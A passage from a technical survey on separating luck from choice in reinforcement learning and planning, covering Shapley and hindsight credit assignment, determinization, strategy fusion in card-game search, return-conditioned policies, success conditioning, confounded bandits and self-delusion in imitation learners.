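where |Z| is the number of actions in Z. The function f(Z) is the actual return minus the return in a replay that replaces the actions in Z with fresh choices from a comparison policy. An equivalent procedure is to replace the actions one by one in a random order, note how far the return falls when action t is replaced, and average over all orders. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced.

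Their main test, SkillLuck, separates two ways of earning a reward. The first action leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a reward of about the same size, and later actions make no difference.

A version with only two actions can be worked out by hand. Suppose the comparison policy chooses at random, and the coin lands as soon as the agent enters the luck branch.

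| Episode | Return | Credit for first action | Credit for final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, right final action | 1 | +1/8 | +3/8 |
| Skill, wrong final action | 0 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| Luck, coin pays | 1 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Luck, coin does not pay | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

The final action on the luck branch correctly gets no credit. Li and colleagues also want the first action to get more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. It does when credit is averaged over the coin (+1/8 versus 0), but it gets twice as much credit for a lucky win as for a skilled one.

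The full task had 100 steps and added noise to every reward. The researchers ran each method 50 times at each noise level. A run succeeded if the agent gave the best action a probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. Without noise, several existing methods matched or beat the Shapley method, whose estimates were slightly rough because it used only one replay per episode. With noise of standard deviation 3 on each reward, the Shapley method beat all the others. REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, both failed. That much noise gives the total reward a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the best choice on the skill branch is worth only about half a point more than the luck branch.

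In a similar task, Fork, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs of each method, the Shapley method succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58 per cent of the time and PPO about 5 per cent. Replay doubled the steps in each episode, but the Shapley method needed only a quarter as many episodes as PPO.

Credit also depends on the comparison policy, even in a task without luck. In DoorKey, the agent takes 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the comparison policy acts randomly, nearly every step earns similar credit, because a mistake at any point would spoil the plan. But the steps after the door earn almost no credit if the comparison policy already knows how to walk to the goal.

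### The assumption behind the replays

A replay needs a rule for setting random results after a change. Li and colleagues reuse the recorded result wherever the replay reaches the same state and takes the same action at the same step, and draw a new result everywhere else. Their Assumption 3.3 justifies this by making the results of different state-action pairs independent, as in Armstrong's lists. They explain that the assumption selects one of the many causal representations that fit the decision process, without restricting the process itself.

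For the two-button machine, this selects the independent coupling. Replacing A with B triggers a new draw, so A gets a credit of +0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss. If the replacement comes from a policy that chooses A half the time, the credits halve to +0.25 and −0.25. An engineer who knew that one coin flip determines the result for both buttons would give no credit in either case.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how much the choice matters. A coin U is worth 100 points if it lands heads (U = 1) and nothing if it lands tails (U = 0), and the agent's action X adds 1 or 0:

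return = 100U + X

Li and colleagues calculate the credit for choosing 1 over 0 as exactly 1, with no variance. This is right if the coin stays the same when the action changes. But under their replay rule, changing the action draws a new coin unless the coin is part of the state. The expected credit would then be +51 after heads and −49 after tails. The average is still 1, but most of each figure comes from luck, which the method is meant to remove. Their stated limitations include the exclusion of correlated noise and the need for a simulator that can return to earlier states.

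### Noise in learning and truth about one event

Hidden-state credit could be more accurate either because it gives the agent a less noisy estimate of which actions are better on average, or because it correctly describes what an action did on one occasion. The experiments above are good evidence that several methods give less noisy estimates. This does not establish that they correctly describe what an action did on one occasion, as a final calculation with the repaired machine shows.

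Suppose the agent presses each button half the time and assumes some coupling. After each round, it draws a response type at random from those that fit its press and payout, in proportion to their probabilities. Its baseline is the average of the two buttons' payouts for that type. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the model matches the data, a single such draw is independent of the action, so the baseline is valid.

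For example, assume that B pays whenever A does. After a win with A, the type must be "both", so the baseline is 1 and the credit is 0. After a loss with A, the type is equally likely to be "only B" or "neither", so the credit is −1/2 or 0. The table compares this assumption with others. The last column gives the average squared credit, a measure of noise.

| Assumption about the machine | Average credit for A | Average credit for B | Average squared credit |
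|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden state, baseline of 5/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 | 0.234 |
| The buttons pay together as rarely as possible | −1/8 | +1/8 | 0.188 |
| Independent | −1/8 | +1/8 | 0.125 |
| B pays whenever A does | −1/8 | +1/8 | 0.063 |

Every row leads to the conclusion that B is better. The last assumption reduces the noise almost fourfold, whether or not it is true of the machine. The agent calculates all four rows from the same presses and payouts, so changing the machine's wiring without changing the odds would not change the table. An agent that chose its hidden-state model by how well it reduced noise would pick the one in which its choices matter least often, even at a machine where they matter as often as the odds allow.

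Explaining a single outcome correctly requires knowing the mechanism that produced it. In Sokoban and the apple task, the designers set the hidden layout and the apple values, so it makes sense to ask what another action would have earned with those facts unchanged. An agent at a sealed machine can only assume how the machine works.

That assumption can also affect how an agent learns, even when the best policy stays the same. Li and colleagues have their agent revisit past episodes more often when they contain actions with large positive or negative credit. At the original two-button machine, there is nothing to learn about which button to press. An agent using that replay rule would still give its rounds high priority if it assumed the "opposite" coupling, but almost none if it assumed the "same" one.

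## Planners that treat luck as a choice

Planning deals with future actions, whereas credit assignment deals with past ones. With a hidden-state model, a planner can find the best actions for each hidden state separately, then average the results over all the states. This is a shortcut because each state is a deterministic problem, which is usually much easier to solve than a random one. But it assumes that the agent will know which state it is in.

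### Maximising before averaging

Let r(a, u) be the payout for action a in hidden state u. The shortcut computes the *expectation of the maximum*:

the sum over u of P(u) × [the largest r(a, u) over all actions a]

An agent that cannot see u has to choose the same action in every hidden state. The best it can achieve is the *maximum of the expectations*:

the largest, over all actions a, of [the sum over u of P(u) × r(a, u)]

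The expectation of the maximum is always at least as large as the maximum of the expectations, because the best action for a given state yields at least as much reward in that state as any action chosen in advance. In the original two-button machine, at least one button pays unless the response type is "neither", which has probability t, so the expectation of the maximum is 1 − t, while the maximum of the expectations is always 1/2.

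Overestimating the machine does no harm if the agent must play anyway. But suppose that before each round the agent can take 0.6 points instead of playing.

| Coupling | Planner's value for playing | True value of playing | Planner's decision | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.5 | Play | 0.5 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0.5 | Skip | 0.6 |
| Opposite | 1 | 0.5 | Play | 0.5 |

The planner has the right odds for both buttons in every row, but its decision depends on how their outcomes are coupled, which no number of presses could reveal. Its estimate is too high by the amount that seeing the hidden state would be worth.

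The planner makes its mistake when the agent is deciding whether to play. It works out the later button press separately for each hidden state, as if the agent could press A in some states and B in others. Once the agent is about to press a button, the planner can average each button's payout over the hidden states, and it correctly gets 1/2 for both.

### Turning outcomes into options

*Determinization* replaces a random planning problem with a deterministic one. FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) does this and passes the result to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems. The agent follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the new state.

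One version of FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every outcome into a separate action. At the machine, "press A" would become "press A and win" and "press A and lose", and the planner would choose the first. This goes further than assuming that it knows the future, because it treats the outcome as something it can choose. It would therefore value a round at 1 point under any coupling, including the "same" coupling, where even an agent that saw the hidden state would average only 1/2.

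FF-Replan nevertheless won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004, using the most likely outcomes. Yoon and colleagues later ran the other version on the same problems. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded on each of five of those problems.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver boxes, with a small chance of driving to the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
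| Travel using actions that rarely succeed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Stack blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Move a tower of discs, with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Drive to a goal, with a small chance of a flat tyre | 7 | 7 | 30 |

In the box problem, a wrong turn only causes delay, and replanning corrects it. The only other planner to succeed in all 30 attempts used advice supplied by people. The tyre problem has two routes, one of which has spare tyres along the way. A flat tyre without a spare ends the trip, but both versions of FF-Replan can plan as if flat tyres never happen, so nothing in their planning favours the route with spares. The travel problem shows the opposite error. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome treats the unreliable actions as if they never work, so it finds no way to reach the goal, even though repeating them would eventually succeed.

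On the 2006 competition problems, the all-outcomes version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of this to how few of the problems required careful reasoning about chance. FF's speed also helped, since planners that did reason about chance often ran out of time.

*Hindsight optimization* is less optimistic. Like Ng and Jordan's PEGASUS, it draws a sequence of random numbers in advance to fix each action's outcome. It then finds the best plan for that future, repeats this for many sequences, and takes the action that most often comes first in the plans. The planner cannot choose the random numbers, but it still makes each plan knowing what they will be. Yoon and colleagues note that the average length of these plans underestimates the true distance to the goal, which is the same inequality as above in terms of costs.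 In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (2008), Yoon, Fern and two other researchers report that such a planner beat FF-Replan on many problems, and give examples where it goes wrong.

PEGASUS avoids this error because it averages each policy's results over all the sequences before comparing policies. Hindsight optimization finds a separate plan for each sequence and then averages the results.

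Determinization remains in use because it is fast. *POrTAL* (2025) describes a robot planner that borrows determinization from FF-Replan and tries to correct a weakness. In the paper's example, a robot is looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but might be on the kitchen table. FF-Replan goes to the desk first and turns back if the cup is missing, while a planner that considers both possibilities checks the table on the way.

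### Strategy fusion in card games

In bridge, a player cannot see the other players' cards. A common method, *perfect information Monte Carlo* search (PIMC), deals the unseen cards at random in ways that fit the play so far. It solves each deal as if all the cards were face up, then chooses the move with the best average result. The bridge program GIB, introduced in 1998, used PIMC and reached roughly human expert level by 2001.

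Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, argued that such methods must play suboptimally no matter how many deals they sample. They called one cause *strategy fusion*, in which the program combines strategies for different deals into one that a player could follow only by knowing the deal. They also identified a separate problem, *non-locality*. An opponent who knows more can steer the game towards favourable positions, so reaching a position is itself evidence about the hidden cards.

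In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (2010), Long, Sturtevant and colleagues asked why PIMC works so well despite these errors. Their example of strategy fusion resembles the offer of 0.6 points. One opening move guarantees a win. The other leads to a choice between two moves, each of which wins in one deal and loses in the other. PIMC rates both openings as certain wins. Strategy fusion causes a bad move here only because a better alternative exists. If the first opening guaranteed a loss, PIMC would correctly choose the second, even though it would still overrate it.

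The researchers generated small artificial games and compared PIMC with an optimal player. One property they varied was *leaf correlation*, the probability that all the final moves from a position give the same result. For the two-button machine, this is the probability that both buttons pay or neither does, which is 2t. The planner's overestimate is 1/2 − t, so it shrinks to zero as leaf correlation rises to 1. PIMC likewise did worst in games with low leaf correlation. It also did much better in games that quickly revealed nearly all the hidden information, because the assumption that the player will know the deal soon becomes true in those games.

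Skat and hearts suit PIMC because their leaf correlation is between 0.8 and nearly 1, and every card played reveals hidden information. Long and colleagues used the artificial games to estimate that PIMC loses only about 0.1 points per game of skat against an optimal player, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In real skat endgames, its mistakes would lose it about 11 tournament points over 180 deals, while luck and other factors produce a standard deviation of 778 points.

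PIMC does worse in poker because betting does not reveal any cards. In a three-card version with a leaf correlation of 0.5, a PIMC player moving second lost 0.166 bets per game to an opponent that exploited its weaknesses. An optimal player moving second wins at least 0.056 bets per game.

Even in bridge, the error matters in some positions. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested several algorithms on a large set of bridge problems from an expert text. Sampling deals solved 66 per cent of them. Payoff-reduction minimaxing, a new algorithm designed to reduce the two errors, solved over 95 per cent and helped the researchers find five mistakes in the text. Hidden cards probably matter more often in textbook problems than in ordinary play, which would explain why PIMC looks worse here than in skat tournaments.

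Other repairs change the search itself. Information set tree search, which *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) describes as a response to strategy fusion, groups all the deals that a player cannot tell apart and chooses one move for the whole group. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) introduces a compromise: the program turns the cards face up only after searching several moves ahead. This improved play most in games where strategy fusion matters most. Waiting until the end of the game to turn them up would remove strategy fusion, but would also lose the computational savings that make PIMC attractive.

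### Assuming success

A planner can also confuse luck with choice by assuming that it will succeed and asking what it probably did. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an approach that turns planning into this kind of question. Each step gets an extra yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward), where rewards are zero or negative so that this is a valid probability. The planner assumes that every step's variable is "yes" ("success" for short) and infers the trajectory:

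P(trajectory | success) is proportional to P(s₁) × the product of P(s′ | s, a) over all steps × exp(total reward)

In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, the first two factors are the same for every possible trajectory, so the planner simply favours trajectories with more reward. In a random environment, assuming success also changes the probabilities of the environment's responses. By Bayes' rule,

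P(s′ | s, a, success) is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

where β(s′) is the probability of success from state s′ onwards. The planner therefore expects chance to favour it. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + log of the average of exp(V(s′))

where V(s′) is the logarithm of β(s′). Because of the exponential, one very good outcome can outweigh several terrible ones.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of −1, and a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The planner starts with no preference between the two actions.

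| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | −1 | −5 |
| Value when the planner assumes success | −1 | −0.69 |
| Probability of choosing it when the planner assumes success | 42% | 58% |
| Probability of choosing it with the dynamics held fixed | 98% | 2% |

When it conditions on success, the planner assigns a probability of 99.995 per cent to the gamble paying off, although the true probability is one half. Levine, quoted in the lecture slides *RL + Inference* (2018), writes that such a policy "assumes a degree of control over the dynamics that is unrealistic".

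Levine's repair uses *variational inference*, which looks for the closest match to a target distribution within a restricted set. The planner considers only distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities and adjusts nothing but the policy. The value then becomes

Q(s, a) = r + the average of V(s′)

This gives the last row of the table. The example has no hidden state, so a planner that models noise as irreducible can make the same mistake by revising the environment's odds in its own favour.

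### Copying lucky gambles

A *return-conditioned* policy is trained on recorded episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. To use the policy, one specifies a high return and takes the predicted action. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with a simple gamble. One action always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A third action is also a losing gamble. The recorded agent chose among the three at random. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1 point, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble that can pay 1. A policy that asks for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns, on average,

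2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The training examples with a return of 1 leave out every gamble that lost. More data would not help, since the proportions are already exact.

Paster and colleagues proved that for such a policy to achieve its goal reliably, conditioning on the goal must leave the environment's probabilities unchanged, given the history so far. Conditioning on a return of 1 violates this requirement because it makes the gamble look certain to succeed. The believed dynamics shift in the same way as in Levine's example, but here the shift comes from selecting episodes.

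Their fix, ESPER, replaces the actual return with an average that does not depend on luck. One neural network sorts episodes into groups. A second network predicts the environment's next state, and the first is penalised if knowing the group makes this prediction easier. The groups therefore reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER labels every episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. The hindsight method of Mesnard and colleagues also trains networks against each other, but it does so to remove information about the action and keep information about luck.

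The best possible average score is 1 in each of the three test tasks. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from an agent that always played there, relying on that mistake. Another task is a shortened version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives scores for simple neural network policies and for Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

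| Task | Return-conditioned | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Replacing the simple network with a transformer barely changed the gamble and 2048 scores. For Connect Four, the paper gives inconsistent scores for the return-conditioned transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. In 2048, using all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5 per cent did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

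ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the networks happen to group the episodes. In a deterministic environment it reduces to ordinary return conditioning, which works well there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three conditions under which return-conditioned learning is known to find the best policy: the dynamics are near-deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action.

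### Why imitating success can still help

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about a closely related method. *Success conditioning* records episodes under a starting policy π₀, keeps the successful ones, and imitates their actions. It is common in training language models, where developers often fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

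π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the probability of success from s under the starting policy. An action therefore gains probability only if it succeeds more often than average. Russo proved that the new policy never has a lower success rate than the old one, even in a random environment.

At the repaired machine, where B pays three times in four, a policy that presses both buttons equally often wins 62.5 per cent of rounds and gets 40 per cent of its wins from A. Copying that proportion raises the win rate to 65 per cent, a relative gain of 4 per cent. Russo shows that the relative gain in a single decision always equals a quantity called *action-influence*:

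(standard deviation of Q over the policy's actions / average of Q)²

Here it is (0.125 / 0.625)², or 0.04. The method typically fails by changing the policy too little, as it does when the actions have similar odds of success. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and one round of success conditioning closes only 1 per cent of the gap between random choice and the best policy.

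This is consistent with the results of Paster and colleagues, who measure performance against a different standard. In their gamble without the third action, a starting policy that chooses the other two equally often has an average return of −0.75. Conditioning on a return of 1 raises the average to −0.17. The new policy is better than the old one, as Russo's theorem implies, but its average is far below the requested return of 1.

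Russo's guarantee covers the probability of whatever event counts as success, so average return can fall if success means something else. Suppose a safe action earns 1 point, while a gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and loses 1 point otherwise. The gamble averages 0.1, and choosing each action half the time averages 0.55. If only a return of 10 counts as success, every successful episode is a gamble, so the new policy always gambles and its average falls to 0.1. Russo's alternative is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and count each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The safe action then succeeds 18 per cent of the time and the gamble 10 per cent, so the new policy chooses the safe action 65 per cent of the time and its average return rises to 0.68.

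A high threshold can help when it separates good actions from the rest more sharply. In Russo's example, 99 of 100 actions have rewards that vary widely and average 0.5, while one reliably earns about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds improve the policy much more than the rescaling method does, but very high ones favour the volatile actions and make the policy perform worse than the starting policy.

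The same explanation applies to Levine's example, where assuming success is equivalent to success conditioning in which an episode succeeds with probability exp(total reward). This raises the average of exp(total reward) from 0.434 to 0.444 but lowers the average reward from −3 to −3.3, because the exponential favors risk.

Russo's guarantee holds for exact conditioning, and a policy learned from limited data may fall short of it. Successful episodes contain lucky events as well as good actions. A policy that copies the actions cannot reproduce the luck, so it may spend its time in states that are rare in its training data. This problem does not arise when a language model writes text, because each chosen token is added to the text so far.

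Repeated conditioning can eventually produce large gains. In Russo's two-action example, exact conditioning would need 230 rounds to choose the better action 99 per cent of the time. Russo left the general theory of repeated conditioning open, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses it.

### Keeping chance separate from choice

A search tree for a game with dice can have two kinds of branching point. At a *decision node*, the planner takes the value of the best action. At a *chance node*, it takes the average value of the possible outcomes. For the two-button machine, the tree starts with a decision between A and B. Each leads to a chance node worth 1/2, so the machine is worth 1/2.

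In *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues study sampling methods for trees with chance nodes, which suit games such as backgammon. In 2021, Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues introduced Stochastic MuZero, which brings chance nodes to planners that learn their own model of the environment. All-outcomes determinization in effect replaces every chance node with a decision node.

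A hidden-state model moves the chance node to the top of the tree. Chance first selects a response type, and the agent then chooses a button. If the planner treats the choices under different response types as separate decisions, it gets the inflated value of 1 − t. To get the right answer, it must require the same choice wherever the agent has the same information. Pressing A and pressing B are then each worth 1/2 on average over the response types, whatever the coupling.

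This requirement also works for longer tasks. With Armstrong's lists of predetermined results, a planner can evaluate each policy on every list, average the values, and choose the policy with the highest average. It will rank the policies exactly as a planner with chance nodes would. The error comes from failing to average over the hidden state before choosing, so a planner can assume that a hidden state exists and still avoid the error.

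## When the hidden state also shapes the agent's choice

At the two-button machine, the coin inside the case doesn't influence which button the agent feels like pressing. In other situations, a hidden fact, which statisticians call an *unobserved confounder*, affects both the agent's choice and the outcome. The agent may then overlook what it could learn about the hidden state from its own inclination, or it may make the opposite mistake and treat its action as evidence about a hidden state that did not influence the action.

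### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that it can predict which machine a gambler will choose from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The casino installs sensors to detect both conditions and adjusts the odds accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

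| Gambler | Lights | Usual choice | Chance that M1 pays | Chance that M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Steady | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their habits win 15 per cent of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent, so the state sends inspectors, who pay gamblers to play a machine picked at random. Each machine then pays out exactly 30 per cent of the time, so the casino passes.

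An agent can beat both figures by noticing which machine it is about to play. If it is about to play M1, it must be in the first or last row, where M1 pays 15 per cent of the time on average and M2 pays 45 per cent. If it is about to play M2, the figures are reversed. An agent that always switches to the other machine therefore wins 45 per cent of the time. Knowing the true row would not improve this, because in every row the better machine is the one the agent was not going to choose.

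A learner that records only its plays and payouts cannot discover this. If it ignores its inclinations when it tries out the machines, its irreducible-noise model gives each machine a 30 per cent chance of paying. Those figures are correct, so the learner cannot tell the machines apart however much data it collects. Bareinboim and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms in the casino, and none chose the better machine more often than chance.

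The learner can fix this without a hidden-state model, just by adding its intention to its history. An irreducible-noise model can then give M2 a 45 per cent chance of paying out after an intention to play M1, without including the cause.

The paper's simulations support this reading. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Each version ran 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time. The table shows average regret, the expected number of wins lost compared with always choosing the better machine.

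| What the learner uses | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Plays and payouts only | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| The intention as well | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| The intention, plus records of habitual play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement came simply from recording the intention. The records of habitual play already show how often a gambler wins by following an intention, so the last learner only had to learn what happens when it goes against one.

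In the second casino, habitual players of M1 win 40 per cent of the time and habitual players of M2 win 15 per cent. When a coin flip assigns the machines, M1 pays out 35 per cent of the time and M2 pays out 37.5 per cent. M1 therefore looks better in the records of habitual play, although M2 does better in the experiment. But the best strategy is again to play the machine the player did not intend to choose, which wins 45 per cent of the time.

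In these simulations, the researchers generated each intention from the casino's formula and gave it to the learner. A real agent would need some process that lets the hidden state influence its first inclination, even after the agent has learned to overrule that inclination.

### Which counterfactuals an agent can sample

An experiment can estimate how often M2 would have paid gamblers who were about to play M1, even though this is a counterfactual question. The experimenter stops gamblers just before they play, notes which machine each one intended to play, and assigns a machine at random. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) call this *counterfactual randomisation* in *Counterfactual Realizability*. Ordinary randomisation also overrides the gambler's choice, but does not record it first.

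Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out the limits of such experiments. They assume that a given patient, or a given round at a slot machine, can pass through each causal mechanism only once. An experimenter with the greatest possible control can set a variable separately for each mechanism that uses it. Even then, the experimenter can sample a combination of counterfactual outcomes only if the outcomes and their causes never require the same variable under two different conditions.

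For example, suppose a college uses one program to screen applications for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. Because each program runs once, an auditor can put different names on the copies sent to the two programs and see how the same application fares when the programs infer different races from the names.

To sample what both buttons would have paid in the same round, an experimenter would have to run the payout mechanism twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim proved that no experiment of this kind can sample the joint outcome of two different actions on the same occasion. Even an experimenter who can record intentions therefore cannot observe the coupling between the two payouts.

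Recording intentions can still narrow the possibilities. In the greedy casino, each machine pays 30 per cent of the time under random assignment, so the chance that both would pay in the same round could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. But whichever machine is intended pays only 15 per cent of the time, so both would pay in at most 15 per cent of rounds. In a sequel, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) study which other counterfactuals can be determined from this kind of data, and what bounds the data place on the rest.

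An agent can sometimes gain by letting the environment react to a trial choice. In another example from the 2025 paper, a woman tries to stay within a daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening she uses either her phone or her computer.

| Strategy | Days within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Choose a device at random | 70% |
| Note her inclination, then choose the best device given that inclination | 75% |
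| Also log in on a random device to see which advertisement appears, then choose | 80% |

The advertisement helps because it reveals more about the hidden factors the platform is exploiting. For problems with this causal structure, Raghavan and Bareinboim proved that their strategy is the best available.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite mistake, which affects programs that learn to act by predicting what an expert would do. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

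Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the chosen box, even though its chance of winning is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

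Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let u be the hidden state, a the action and o the observation that follows. An agent that treats its action as evidence computes

P(u | a, o) is proportional to P(u) × P(a | u) × P(o | u, a)

An agent that treats its action as an intervention leaves out the middle factor:

P(u | do(a), o) is proportional to P(u) × P(o | u, a)

The factor P(a | u) describes how the expert's action depends on the hidden state u. It belongs in the calculation when the expert acts. When the agent acts without access to u, including this factor wrongly treats the agent's own action as evidence about u. The agent can still learn about u from what happens after its action.

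A slot machine with five arms shows how strong the false evidence can be. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Before its first pull, the agent gives every arm a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Its belief that the arm it pulls is the best then changes as follows.

| Result of the first pull | Belief if the action counts as evidence | Belief if the action counts as an intervention |
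|---|---|---|
| Win | 82% | 43% |
| Loss | 33% | 8% |

An agent that counts its pull as evidence becomes more confident in the arm even after a loss. The pull multiplies the odds favoring that arm over any other by 6, and the loss divides them by 3, so they double. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When actions counted as evidence, the agent settled on the best arm in only one run. In another, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won 5 rounds. When actions counted as interventions, the agent ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs.

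The remedy requires knowing the causal order. If someone hid the prize after seeing which box the agent chose, the choice could determine where the prize was. An agent that models only the statistical pattern cannot tell whether the prize was hidden before or after the choice.

Language models face the same problem, because their own words become part of the text they use to predict the next word. Ortega and colleagues invent a conversation in which a fast-food chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but the chatbot gives the same answer the next time the customer asks. The proposed remedy would treat the customer's words as evidence and the chatbot's words as interventions. This distinction makes little difference when the observations already reveal the hidden state, and none when there is no confounder.

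To train an agent this way, the researchers let it choose an action and then ask the expert what they would have done. The agent receives a penalty if it gave the expert's action a low probability, and the episode continues from the action the agent actually took. This requires an expert who is available during training. With only recordings, nobody knows what the expert would have done after the agent took a different action, because the hidden state behind the recording is unknown. Ortega and colleagues leave that problem open. More recordings would not solve it, because they all come from experts who knew the hidden state.

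The casino and the boxes need different treatment because the action has different causes in each. Drunkenness and the lights helped produce the gambler's first intention, so that intention is evidence about them. The imitator's random pick is not evidence of where the prize is, because the prize's location did not affect it.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI avoids self-delusion by design, since its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and do not predict them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study what happens without this separation. Their *joint AIXI* applies a universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if a single process generated both. After a history h and a new action a, the weight of hypothesis ν is

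new weight of ν is proportional to original weight of ν × ν(h, a)

The factor ν(h, a) includes how well the hypothesis predicted the agent's actions. So when joint AIXI considers an action, it shifts weight towards hypotheses that predicted that action, and uses the new weights to forecast what will follow. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, whereas *causal decision theory* considers only what the action would cause.

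A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two universes. In the good universe, the agent presses button A 90 per cent of the time, and either button pays with probability 0.9. In the bad universe, it presses button B 90 per cent of the time, and either button pays with probability 0.1. The choice of button doesn't affect the payout in either universe. If the universes start out equally likely, a standard agent expects each button to pay half the time. An agent that updates on its own action expects an 82 per cent chance of a payout if it presses A and 18 per cent if it presses B.

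Suppose this agent always presses A, but the machine pays only 10 per cent of the time. Each press multiplies the odds of the good universe by 9, and each loss divides them by 9, so a losing round leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. A winning round multiplies the odds by 81, so the agent becomes ever more certain that it lives in the good universe, even though it loses nine rounds in ten.

This agent would correct its mistake if it also gave some weight to a universe in which it always presses A and wins 10 per cent of the time, because that hypothesis would soon outweigh the others. Joint AIXI considers a vast range of hypotheses, but it is not guaranteed to correct such mistakes in general, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than any of them.

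Wyeth and Hutter proved that the joint mixture can fail even in a very simple environment, where the observation is always a copy of the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the next observation being a copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations falls towards zero. The mixture used by standard AIXI always gives that series at least some fixed positive probability.

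Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if the joint mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture eventually makes correct predictions in any deterministic computable environment, including the copying environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever fail in the copying environment. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable and were constructed in the proof specifically to mislead the mixture. Joint AIXI chooses its actions to earn reward, and might never produce such a sequence.

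### Treating the evidence as real

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends updating on one's own actions. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, which include both the agent and its surroundings. The paper argues that an agent inside the world is often similar to other agents, for instance because they share a base model. Its own choice is then evidence about what the others will do.

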